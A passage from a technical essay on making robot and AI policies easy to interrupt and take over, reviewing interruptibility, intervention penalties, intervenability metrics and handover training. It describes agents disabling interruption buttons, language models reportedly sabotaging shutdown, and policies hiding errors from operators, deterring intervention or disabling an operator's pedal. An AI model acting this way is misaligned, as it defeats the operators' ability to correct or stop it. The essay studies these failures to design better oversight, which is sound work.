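*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes a different remedy. In its example, an agent interrupted during training learns to leave its work, disable the interruption button and return. Under the proposal, pressing the button switches the agent's inputs to a simulation, where it continues to work and earn reward while the operator moves the real robot. This removes the reason to resist, but the agent would need an accurate update when it regains control of the robot, because it has not seen what the operator did.

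Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### Several agents learning together

A group of agents can learn to avoid interruptions even if each would be safely interruptible alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Adam's braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely enough to deter him, even though his brakes still work. A log would record fewer interventions, as it would if the driving had improved.

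El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a standard for such groups. Every agent must keep exploring, and what it learns from a given state and set of actions must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning agents meet this standard if they can see one another's actions, but not if they see only their own.

Suppose two agents earn a point whenever they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent picks 0 in 10% of its free moves, and an operator's interruptions force it to pick 1. When the first agent picks 0, it earns a point 10% of the time without interruptions, but 1% of the time if interruptions control 90% of the second agent's moves. The first agent can't detect that the operator caused the difference, so it undervalues 0.

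The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and to discard those steps from training. The proof requires that interruptions not depend on how the discarded step turns out. If operators step in because an action is going wrong, discarding those steps would remove the bad outcomes and make the action look safer than it is.

### Punishing the policy for interventions

Some robotics researchers deliberately teach the policy to avoid interventions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an operator intervenes and 0 for every other step, and the policy needs no other reward.

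They reason that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a policy that copies her learns to brake late and hard. One trained to avoid her interventions can learn not to get so close, because the penalty for an intervention also lowers the value of earlier states. With a discount of 0.95 per step, an action that makes an intervention certain ten steps later is worth about −0.6.

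Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. In one condition, the expert usually intervened when its action was clearly better than the robot's, by a separate estimate of each action's value. In another, it intervened at random. They also tested HG-DAgger, which trains the policy to copy the expert's corrections. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert.

| Task and expert's own level | Penalty, well-timed interventions | Penalty, random interventions | Copying corrections |
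|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, about 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen, about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking, about 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking, about 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 |

The timing of interventions evidently carries a lot of information, especially when the expert is bad at the task. The method also worked with a human operator and a real robot arm. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

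Q-learning is indifferent to interruptions, but it can still learn to avoid them here because the penalty is part of the reward *r*, which both update rules use. If the off-switch test used only this reward, the direct route would be worth −0.5 on average and the button route 0, so Q-learning would also learn to press the button. Standing still would also score 0, unless the operator intervened to get the robot moving.

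### Avoiding errors or avoiding attention

A policy can reduce its intervention penalty by making fewer errors or by making errors that the operator is less likely to act on. Suppose each intervention carries a penalty of 1, the policy makes a serious error in 20% of runs, and the operator intervenes in 90% of those. The average penalty is then 0.18 per run. Halving the error rate reduces it to 0.09, but so does halving the operator's chance of intervening, for example by working where the robot's hand blocks her view. Bob's car reduced the penalty in a third way, by making it dangerous to intervene.

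Luo and colleagues' mathematical guarantee excludes these possibilities by assuming a fixed probability that the expert responds to a clearly bad action. Under this assumption, the policy can't lower that probability by hiding the error. Their robot experiments gave no sign of evasion, since the arm did insert the peg and unfold the cloth. But the tasks were short and closely supervised, so the policy had little opportunity to hide a mistake.

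The guarantee also weakens if the expert tolerates larger errors before stepping in. An operator who finds takeovers awkward will probably tolerate more, so a poor interface could make this kind of training less effective.

The main argument for the penalty is that interventions contain information about mistakes, which a designer loses by ignoring them. With real people, though, that information is less precise than in Luo and colleagues' simulations. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed human interventions and found that the robot's latest action was about as good, relative to the best one available, just before an intervention as at other times. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed over several steps before the intervention. Penalising only the last action may therefore penalise the wrong one.

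Operators sometimes intervene for reasons other than a mistake by the policy. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned, so the researchers wrote a procedure for their operator. It called for full human control in the first three to five episodes and again after five failures in a row. Penalising the policy for these interventions would penalise it for takeovers that the experimenters had scheduled.

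Newer methods limit the damage by still rewarding the task itself. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a fading penalty over several steps before an intervention, penalizes only the first few interventions in an episode, and keeps the penalty too small to outweigh the reward for success. Lin and colleagues similarly subtract a weighted penalty for human interventions in UniIntervene, the predecessor of the system that cut the human intervention rate below 1%.

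Even a small penalty for interventions gives the policy some incentive to avoid the operator. If success earns a reward of 1 and an intervention subtracts 0.1, preventing an intervention raises the policy's expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of success by less than 10 percentage points.

### Indifferent, but impossible to take over from

A safely interruptible policy has no incentive to resist the operator, but also none to prepare for her to take over. Another test by Leike and colleagues illustrates the problem. An agent on its way to some gold can drink whisky for a small bonus, after which 90% of its moves are random. Rainbow drank the whisky because off-policy learning values each state as if the agent will act well from then on. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it.

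The same assumption can affect a robot's choice of grip. Suppose a policy can use either grip from the earlier drill example, but balancing now works slightly better when nobody takes over. The operator takes over in one run out of five, while the bit is turning:

| Chance of finishing the task | Firm grip | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody takes over | 90% | 92% |
| If the operator takes over | 88% | 30% |
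| Average over all runs | 89.6% | 79.6% |

A safely interruptible policy learns to maximise the first row, so it balances the drill and leaves the operator with a state she usually can't recover from. A policy that takes interruptions into account, and gets credit when the operator finishes the job, maximises the last row and chooses the firm grip. But that policy could do even better, at 92%, by balancing the drill and disabling the operator's pedal, so learning from takeovers gives it an incentive to prevent them as well as to make them go well.

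Orseau and Armstrong recognised a version of this problem. A robot that knows someone will switch it off at 2 a.m. every night should accept the interruption and leave its work in good order beforehand. They thought this might need "a completely different solution".

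## Has any model been trained to be easier to intervene on?

Researchers have trained several models to make better use of a person's help, but the clearest examples are image classifiers. A classifier makes one decision about one picture, so nobody has to take over from it mid-task. Classifiers are still useful for studying what training should reward to make a model easy for people to correct.

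### Correcting an attribute

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that predict human-readable attributes and base their answer on those attributes alone. One graded arthritis from knee X-rays using ten attributes, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that attribute, and the model recalculates the grade.

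The models lost little accuracy by relying only on the attributes. On the X-rays, the best versions had a slightly smaller typical error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). On the birds, the best version misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

A robot policy could use attributes in the same way. If it recorded the third screw as tight, an operator could make a partial correction by changing the record to "loose" and letting the robot go back to that screw.

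### Measuring the benefit of a correction

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure how much such corrections help. They use a loss, a number that is higher when a prediction is worse, and define

intervenability = average of (loss before the correction − loss after it).

The average covers many examples and many possible corrections. In the experiments, software simulates the user by replacing some of the predicted attributes with the true ones.

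Here are two invented models. The percentages are the probabilities each gives to the right answer, and the loss is the standard one, minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Intervenability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 (74%) | 0.15 (86%) | 0.15 |
| B | 0.90 (41%) | 0.20 (82%) | 0.70 |

Model B scores more than four times as high, although it is worse both before and after the correction. Training only to maximise this score could raise it by making the uncorrected predictions worse. The loss has no upper limit, so the score could keep rising as the model got worse. A perfect model would score zero, because corrections could not improve it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, scores corrections by how much they change accuracy, so its score needs the same care.

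Laguna and colleagues warn that naively maximising intervenability may make predictions worse. Their remedy is to start with the ordinary loss and subtract intervenability with a weight β:

loss before − β × (loss before − loss after) = (1 − β) × loss before + β × loss after.

Training minimises this total. Model A now has a lower total than Model B for any β between 0 and 1, because its loss is lower in both columns.

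The choice of β matters when one model is better before a correction and the other is better after. Suppose correction takes Model C from 0.60 to 0.10. At β = 0.5, its total is 0.35 and Model A's is 0.225, so training favours A. At β = 1, the totals are 0.10 and 0.15, so training favours C. The two models tie at β = 0.86. If we interpret β as the share of cases that people will correct, Model C is the better choice only when that share is above 86%.

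Laguna and colleagues used β = 1 in their experiments, which removes the loss before the correction from the formula, as if a user were going to correct every case. This could have produced models that performed poorly when no one corrected them, so their results without corrections are an important check.

### Fine-tuning an ordinary network

The method does not require a network with built-in attributes. It needs a fairly small set of examples with attribute labels, and works in three steps:

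1. Train a probe, a small model that predicts the attributes from the network's internal activations.
2. When a user changes an attribute, search for new activations that match the change according to the probe while staying close to the original ones.
3. Run the rest of the network on the new activations to get a new answer.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the later layers so that the new answers are more accurate. The earlier layers stay fixed.

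Laguna and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, photographs of animals, birds and everyday objects, and two collections of chest X-rays. They compared it with the untuned network, a concept bottleneck model and three other ways of adding attributes to a trained network: inserting a bottleneck, training the network to predict the attributes as a second task, and supplying the attributes as extra inputs.

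For the X-rays, the task was to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and the attributes were 13 labels taken from radiologists' reports. The table gives results for the larger collection, MIMIC-CXR, which has 54,276 images. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | AUROC without corrections | Effect of corrections |
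|---|---|---|
| Untuned network | 0.789 | No benefit |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.765 | Less benefit than with fine-tuning for intervenability |
| Bottleneck added afterwards | 0.801 | Slight benefit, none or harm |
| Attributes as a second task | 0.785 | No benefit or harm |
| Attributes as extra inputs | 0.773 | No benefit or harm |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.808 | Clear benefit |

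Editing the untuned network's activations to match the true labels didn't help, even though those labels should nearly determine the answer. An X-ray that shows one of the specific conditions on the list shows an abnormality more or less by definition. The network had evidently learned to reach its answer in some other way. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model will use a correction just because the correction is informative.

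Fine-tuning with β = 1 did little or no damage to the uncorrected predictions here. Without corrections, AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.873 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and stayed at 0.996 on the animal photographs. Keeping the new activations close to the original ones probably helped, because the later layers still trained on inputs similar to their usual ones. On the synthetic data, corrections still had a clear effect when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size, or about 50 examples.

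Laguna and colleagues do not think every model should score highly. If the attributes have little to do with the answer, a good model should ignore them. A low score can also mean the model already predicts the attributes almost perfectly.

### Practising with corrections

*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2023) argues that corrections often work badly because models never encounter them in training. Its model, IntCEM, is trained on simulated corrections. IntCEM represents each attribute by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the attribute's predicted probability. A correction replaces the mixture with the list for the corrected value.

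At each training step, the software corrects about a quarter of the attributes at random. It then makes a series of up to six further corrections, chosen by a part of the model that learns which attribute to ask about next. The prediction loss combines the losses at the start and end of the series:

(loss at start + 1.1^*T* × loss at end) / (1 + 1.1^*T*),

where *T* is the number of further corrections. This has the same form as Laguna and colleagues' weighted objective, with β rising from 0.52 for one correction to 0.64 for six. The model therefore can't improve its total by ignoring its performance at the start. Other terms in the training objective reward accurate attributes and well-chosen questions.

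The table compares IntCEM with CEM, a model of the same architecture, on bird photographs and on a difficult face-recognition task with 256 classes. The experimenters chose the corrected attributes at random.

| Attributes corrected | Birds, IntCEM | Birds, CEM | Faces, IntCEM | Faces, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76–78% | 79% | 31–38% | 31% |
| 25% | 88.5% | 84.1% | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 52.0% | 38.8% |
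| All | 99.9% | 96.8% | 70.0% | 48.1% |

The ranges in the first row cover three training settings. On the birds, IntCEM is slightly less accurate than CEM before any corrections but overtakes it once a quarter of the attributes are corrected. CEM was also trained with random corrections, so the gains come from other parts of IntCEM's method, such as the heavier penalty for errors that remain after a series of corrections. When IntCEM chose which quarter of the attributes to ask about, its accuracy on the birds rose to 94.1%.

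The same training made the model more vulnerable to wrong corrections. When the experimenters deliberately supplied wrong attributes, IntCEM's accuracy collapsed after a handful of them, while CEM withstood more. The drop was even steeper when IntCEM chose the attributes, because errors in those attributes had more influence. IntCEM was trained only on correct corrections, so it had no incentive to learn to discount wrong ones. A robot trained this way might follow a mistaken nudge as readily as a helpful one.

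### When true corrections do not help

Even accurate corrections can make a model's predictions worse. In one of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' tests, models predicted whether 12 handwritten digits summed to at least half the maximum possible. One version of the concept bottleneck model had an AUROC of 0.861 without corrections, 0.799 with a quarter of the digits corrected, and 0.819 with all of them corrected.

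The likely cause is leakage, in which the predicted value of an attribute also carries other information. For example, a model might use scores of 0.93 and 0.97 for "black wings" to distinguish two species, although both scores mean the wings are black. Correcting either score to 1 erases the distinction. IntCEM avoids this loss because its lists of numbers can carry extra information even after a correction.

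Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, that this extra information can also do harm. When they added speckled noise to the test images, CEM stayed much less accurate than on clean images even after they had corrected every attribute, because the noise had also corrupted the extra information. IntCEM had a milder version of the same problem. Their remedy, MixCEM, relies less on the extra information when its attribute predictions are uncertain, and it made better use of corrections on noisy images.

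They also propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability, which requires a model to be at least as accurate after a correction as an ideal classifier that sees only the corrected attributes. A model can score well on the difference in loss by doing badly before the correction, but that doesn't help it meet this standard. The standard seems especially relevant to robots, since operators tend to step in when conditions are unusual.

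Average accuracy can also rise even when interventions introduce new errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adjusting the attributes to match image labels raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 81.74% to 87.06%. The adjustments corrected 41.08% of the wrong answers, which added 7.5 percentage points, but made 2.67% of the right answers wrong, which removed 2.2. The tests of web agents showed a similar mix of rescued and spoiled tasks.

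Another weakness is that correcting one attribute usually leaves related ones unchanged. When a user confirms that a bird has white wings, a standard model doesn't update its prediction for the belly, even though a white belly is now more likely. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a small network to make these updates. On the animal photographs, the model needed 12 corrections per image to reach 98% accuracy with this network and 19 without it. The number of corrections is a better measure of the user's effort than the size of the improvement, but it doesn't show how long each correction takes.

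In nearly all of these results, software rather than a person supplied the true attributes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), twelve dermatology experts each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck model. Seven of them edited attributes, but only 14 of their 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. The experts who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, and those who made none 78.0%.

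In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Of the 52 who could edit attributes, 23 did so. About two-thirds of their 243 edits were not simple corrections, because people also moved the sliders to express doubt or to see how the suggestion would change. The edits tended to improve a poor model's suggestions and worsen a good model's. Neither experiment used a model trained on simulated corrections, so we don't know whether such training would have helped. But training that assumes every edit is a true correction would misrepresent most of these players' edits.

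### From one picture to a series of actions

Some policies that act over time also use attributes. In *LICORICE* (2024), researchers corrupted a fifth of a policy's attributes at random in simulation, and reward rose as they restored more of the true values. In one task, correcting the attribute for whether a door was open was enough to change what the agent did. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to teams of robots. Attribute errors were especially common when the policies moved from simulation to the real world. Nobody could correct errors in the part of the network that bypassed the attributes.

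Choosing the right attributes can make such corrections more effective. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a method that selects attributes for their importance to the policy's decisions. After corrections to a random subset, policies built with this method earned more reward than those built with any other selection method. The advantage was 87% in a simple grid world and 40% in a pole-balancing task, but only 4% and 0.5% in two Atari games.

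These experiments come closest to the loose-screw example, but they measure how well the policy performs after a correction while it stays in control, not whether a person could continue the task herself. A policy could respond perfectly to "the third screw is loose" while balancing the drill in a grip that no operator could take over.

Time also complicates the correction. A classifier uses an edited attribute once, whereas a robot may predict its attributes again from every new camera image. If the operator marks the screw as loose but it still looks tight, the policy will undo the edit a fraction of a second later unless the software preserves it. If the software preserves the edit for too long, the robot may tighten the screw and still treat it as loose. A classifier's user can take a minute to decide which attribute is wrong because the X-ray won't change, but a robot's surroundings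 may change while its operator decides.

An experimenter could still apply the weighted objective to partial corrections by training a policy to do well in paired runs, one with a correction and one without. For full takeovers, a person or a surrogate operator would have to finish one run of each pair, which the classifier experiments did not require.

### Leaving choices to the person

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to stop where a programmer has a real choice to make. The assistant suggests the next piece of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and continues writing.

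The goal is to increase the programmer's empowerment, which is how much her next action influences what happens later. Ellis and colleagues define it as

empowerment = *I*(next piece of text she writes; later text | text so far),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. If she has four equally likely ways to continue and each leads to a different program, her choice carries 2 bits of information. If there is only one sensible way to continue, it carries none, and the assistant might as well write that part for her.

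Calculating this directly would be difficult. Ellis and colleagues instead use the uncertainty about what she will write next as an approximate upper limit, since her text can't carry more information than that. They estimate the uncertainty from the probability a language model gives to the text that actually follows. For each training example, they take a point in an existing program and keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, which works out to about 80% in the main simulations.

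Suppose a programmer has typed "for i" at the start of a loop. With invented probabilities, the calculation might go like this:

| Next piece | Probability | Total probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| in | 99% | 99% |
| range | 95% | 94% |
| (n) | 90% | 85% |
| : | 99% | 84% |
| First command inside the loop | 30% | 25% |

The training example ends after the colon, so the assistant learns to finish the routine line and leave the loop body to the programmer.

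Uncertainty is an imperfect sign that a choice is important. A variable's name may be hard to predict even though it doesn't affect what the program does, and a command that deletes a folder may be easy to predict even though it warrants a pause. The total probability also falls with length, so the example would end after 22 pieces even if each had a 99% probability and the programmer had nothing to decide.

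Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants on 4,138 programming problems, using solutions written by a language model in place of human code. They tested the assistants on 554 other problems, with two larger models acting as the programmer. The table shows the share of problems solved with the trained assistant and with the best alternative. The alternatives included untrained assistants and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

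| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came first in every row, although its lead in the fifth could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192%, is misleading because it matches only the fourth row, and only when the method is compared with a weaker alternative that solved 9.7%. The comparison also doesn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so some of the benefit may come from interfering less than the other assistants do.

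Ellis and colleagues also calculate a score that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program scores 0.999 to the power of (0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written), and an incorrect one scores 0. If she read 1,000 tokens of suggestions and wrote 200 herself, a correct program would score 0.82. The weights are guesses about how tiring reading and writing are, but the score does include effort, which intervention counts leave out.

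Eighteen people then tried the assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Each person worked alone on one of two programming problems for 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant, in random order.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 14 | 4 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 |
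| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but the difference in relevance could be due to chance. Its suggestions were about half as long, which might explain both the preference and the smaller number of deletions. People deleted more of its text relative to the average length of a suggestion (22% against 16%), although the suggestions they accepted may have differed in length from the rest. After a pilot, the researchers lowered the probability threshold for this study from about 80% to about 6%, so the assistant continued well past the point where the simulated version would have stopped.

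The programmer in these experiments never really takes over, because she is in charge throughout and the text stays where it is while she thinks. We therefore learn more from the method about when to hand over than about what state to leave the task in. A robot trained in a similar way might fetch the drill, hold it still above the bench and wait for the operator to choose a screw, which would be a good moment for a handover. But the robot's next movement may also be hard to predict because the bit has started to slip, and stopping then would hand the operator the drill when it is hardest to control.

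## How could ease of takeover be scored in a policy's training, and how could the score be gamed?

An assistant that stops at a good moment solves only part of the problem, because operators also take over at moments the policy didn't choose. Training could reward a policy for leaving the task in a state that the operator can finish from, whenever she steps in. Nobody appears to have trained a robot policy this way, so the following objective is purely an illustration:

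score = *S* + *w* × *M*.

*S* is the policy's success rate when it works alone, *M* is the operator's recovery value averaged over random handover times (the average height of the takeover curve), and *w* is a weight the designer chooses. The score adds two levels of success instead of rewarding the difference a person makes, so the policy gains nothing by doing badly on its own.

### Applying it to the drill

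In the drill example, suppose the firm-grip policy succeeds in 90% of runs alone and the balancing policy in 92%. Averaging the operator's results over the five stages of the earlier takeover table gives these scores:

| | Firm grip | Balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone, *S* | 90% | 92% |
| Average recovery value, *M* | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| Lowest recovery value at any stage | 80% | 30% |
| Score at *w* = 0.05 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
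| Score at *w* = 0.2 | 107.3 | 105.4 |

The preferred policy changes at *w* = (92 − 90)/(86.4 − 67.0), or about 0.10. Above that weight, training favours the firm grip.

The answer depends on how the experimenter picks the handover times. The averages above count each stage equally. If she instead spreads the times evenly over the task, longer stages count for more. Suppose the robot spends 40% of its time waiting, 40% reaching, 5% in each of the next two stages, including turning the screw, and 10% in the last. The harmless waiting and reaching stages then account for 80% of the handovers, and *M* is 83.1% for the firm grip and 77.0% for balancing. The weight at which the preference changes more than triples, to 0.33.

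With a constraint, training would instead maximise *S* alone, but only among policies whose recovery value stays above a floor at every stage. A floor of 75% allows the firm grip but excludes balancing. A floor of 85% excludes both, because the operator completes only 80% of tasks even when she starts from scratch. A more sensible floor would be relative, for example no more than 10 percentage points below her baseline for each stage in the takeover table, which would still allow the firm grip and exclude balancing.

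The weighted score lets a policy make up for bad takeovers with better solo work. At *w* = 0.2, balancing would again have the higher score if its solo success reached 94%. Under the constraint, even a perfect solo record would not make up for a stage where the operator succeeds 30% of the time. This strictness seems right for a task where a failed takeover injures somebody, but excessive for one where it wastes a screw. The constraint is also harder to check, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be below the true minimum.

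Both versions need a learning algorithm that credits the policy with what happens after the handover. Algorithms designed to be indifferent to interruption do not do this.

### The cost of measuring each part

Suppose training uses 10,000 handovers. In each one, the operator takes 30 seconds to finish the task, or 5 seconds to answer each of three questions about the task's state.

| Part of the measure | What it needs | Operator's time |
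|---|---|---|
| Command jump | The commands just before and after the switch | None |
| Recovery value | One attempt to finish from each state | 83 hours |
| State legibility | Three answers about each state | 42 hours |

A computer can calculate the command jump at every step if it has a measurement or good estimate of where the operator's hand would be. Recovery matters more, but a small jump does not guarantee it, and measuring it takes far more operator time. Reinforcement learning can easily require a million attempts, and testing recovery in each would keep one operator busy for about four working years. Legibility is the hardest part to automate, since a model's correct answers to the questions show only that the model could interpret the scene.

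### Surrogate operators

Most of the recovery attempts in training would therefore have to come from a surrogate operator, a model that stands in for a person. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built one from less than five minutes of recorded teleoperation. At each point, the surrogate finds the recorded commands closest to the robot hand's current pose and gripper opening, picks one at random, favoring the closest, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands from that recording. It also adds bursts of random error so training covers more situations.

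The researchers used this lookup surrogate to train a "copilot" that adds small corrections to an operator's commands. Sixteen people tested the copilot on a real arm for over 20 hours. Twelve were novices who meshed gears or inserted pegs, and four were experienced operators who threaded a nut. The copilot raised success on the nut by up to 30%. On gear meshing, novices did better with it than with a copilot trained on a different surrogate, a neural network that imitated the recordings. The lookup surrogate had also produced the better copilot in simulation, so simulation correctly predicted the better surrogate for this one task.

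This is indirect evidence that the surrogate resembles people. Sha and colleagues found a more direct reason for caution when they paired the copilot, in simulation, with operators it had not trained with. The table shows average progress on threading the nut.

| Simulated operator | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup surrogate, used in training | 16% | 81% |
| Imitating network | 3% | 21% |
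| Expert | 61% | 74% |
| Expert with delays | 49% | 65% |
| Expert with random errors | 24% | 69% |

The copilot helped every operator on this task, but by widely varying amounts. On peg insertion, though, it lowered the expert's progress from 99% to 93%. An objective based on one surrogate could badly misjudge how well another operator would do.

A lookup surrogate may also measure recovery poorly, because its recordings show people doing the task from the start and may contain nothing like a drill balanced on two fingers. The lookup uses only the gripper's pose and opening, so the surrogate would respond to a slipping drill as it would to a secure one. Recordings of real takeovers from bad states would help, but someone would have to collect them.

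*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) used a neural network as the stand-in for a human supervisor in some runs. Its method, PPL, trains a simulated car from interventions. The screen shows the car's predicted path for the next second, and the supervisor takes over if the path looks bad. PPL then assumes that she would also prefer her action to the car's at the next four predicted steps, and trains the policy on those preferences. Five students supervised one set of runs. In another, a driving network took over whenever the prediction showed the car crashing, leaving the road or driving too slowly.

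Cai and colleagues ran six older methods with both people and a stand-in, which allows a rare comparison between the two. Success here means the trained car completes its route with nobody supervising.

| Method | Success after training by people | Success after training by stand-in | Steps controlled by people | Steps controlled by stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 80% | 29% | 20% |
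| PVP | 46% | 56% | 49% | 25% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 45% | 49% | 32% | 29% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 36% | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| IWR | 23% | 33% | 52% | 27% |
| HACO | 11% | 36% | 63% | 26% |
| EIL | 1% | 11% | 69% | 39% |

PPL trained for 6,000 steps with the stand-in, and every other result comes from 10,000 steps. The methods ranked almost the same by success with the stand-in as with people, and only IWR and HACO changed places. Every method had higher success with the stand-in, even though it drove worse than people did (83% against 95%).

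The stand-in was a poor guide to human effort. In the four older methods that leave the decision to the supervisor, people controlled the car about twice as often as the stand-in did. The two DAgger methods, which ask for help when the policy is uncertain, needed the least control after PPL when people supervised, but more than every other method except EIL when the stand-in did. A team using only the stand-in could therefore have picked a method that was tiring for people. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Sha and colleagues checked the most important point here, whether a stand-in fails to rescue a half-finished task in the same states as a person would.

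### Random handovers between language models

An objective close to the candidate one already exists for language models. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to solve school mathematics problems together with a weaker one. After each word, a simulated coin toss decided which model would write the next. Only the stronger model learned, and it learned from solutions that ended correctly, so it had to write text that its partner could continue.

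The stronger model initially used a special notation in 99% of its answers, but stopped using it within 20 updates. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33%, still above the partner's 24%. Training it alone with the same simple algorithm lowered accuracy by a similar amount but left the notation in place, so the handovers removed the notation but probably did not cause most of the drop in accuracy.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to competition mathematics with a more modern algorithm. The partner was a frozen copy of the model from before training. In the tests, the two models alternated after each reasoning step, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

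| Training | Solved alone | Solved with handovers | Share of solo success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty for diverging from the partner | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| With random handovers | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

Random handovers in training nearly eliminated the loss, with little or no drop in solo success. The last column can be misleading, as the second row shows. That model kept 98% of its solo success mainly because its solo success was lower to begin with, and it solved the fewest problems with a partner.

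Training with random handovers raised the score by 2.3 percentage points over ordinary training. That gain is about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each score, but it appeared on all four sets of problems. Training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8, because each step took about twice as long, although the best version came after fewer steps.

Because control keeps alternating, these tests resemble the version of recovery value in which the operator may hand control back. The partner never had to finish alone, and Jiao and colleagues point out that it might succeed without understanding what the stronger model wrote. The partner also doesn't resemble a person. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with partners matched to particular levels of human skill, but they consider the lack of suitable models the main obstacle.

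### Staying where recovery is possible

The constraint has a precedent in robotics. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits control between a task policy, which maximizes reward, and a recovery policy, which steers back to safety. For each action the task policy proposes, a trained network estimates the chance of a later violation, such as toppling a block, giving less weight to violations further in the future. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

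Suppose the discount is 0.8 per step and the threshold is 0.3. A violation that is certain in six steps has a risk of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, so the task policy continues. At five steps the risk is about 0.33, and the recovery policy takes over. The network learns from recorded violations before the robot starts to practise. During practice, the software attributes the result of each rescue to the action the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this step, the task policy rarely completed the task.

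Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method across six simulated tasks, and 3 times as many on a surgical robot avoiding obstacles. Methods that subtracted a weighted penalty for risk were sensitive to the choice of weight, whereas Recovery RL worked over a range of thresholds. This is a practical reason to prefer a constraint to a weighted sum, though the sensitivity test covered only one task.

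To adapt the method to takeover, a designer would train the network to predict the probability that the operator would fail to finish, which is one minus the recovery value. In the original method, a state counts as safe if software can avoid a violation from there, so if the recovery policy were good at two-finger balancing, the network would rate a grip as safe even if no person could take over from it. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred, so the network had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person could be called in where a recovery policy is hard to learn. That person would need time to react, so the network would have to signal danger earlier.

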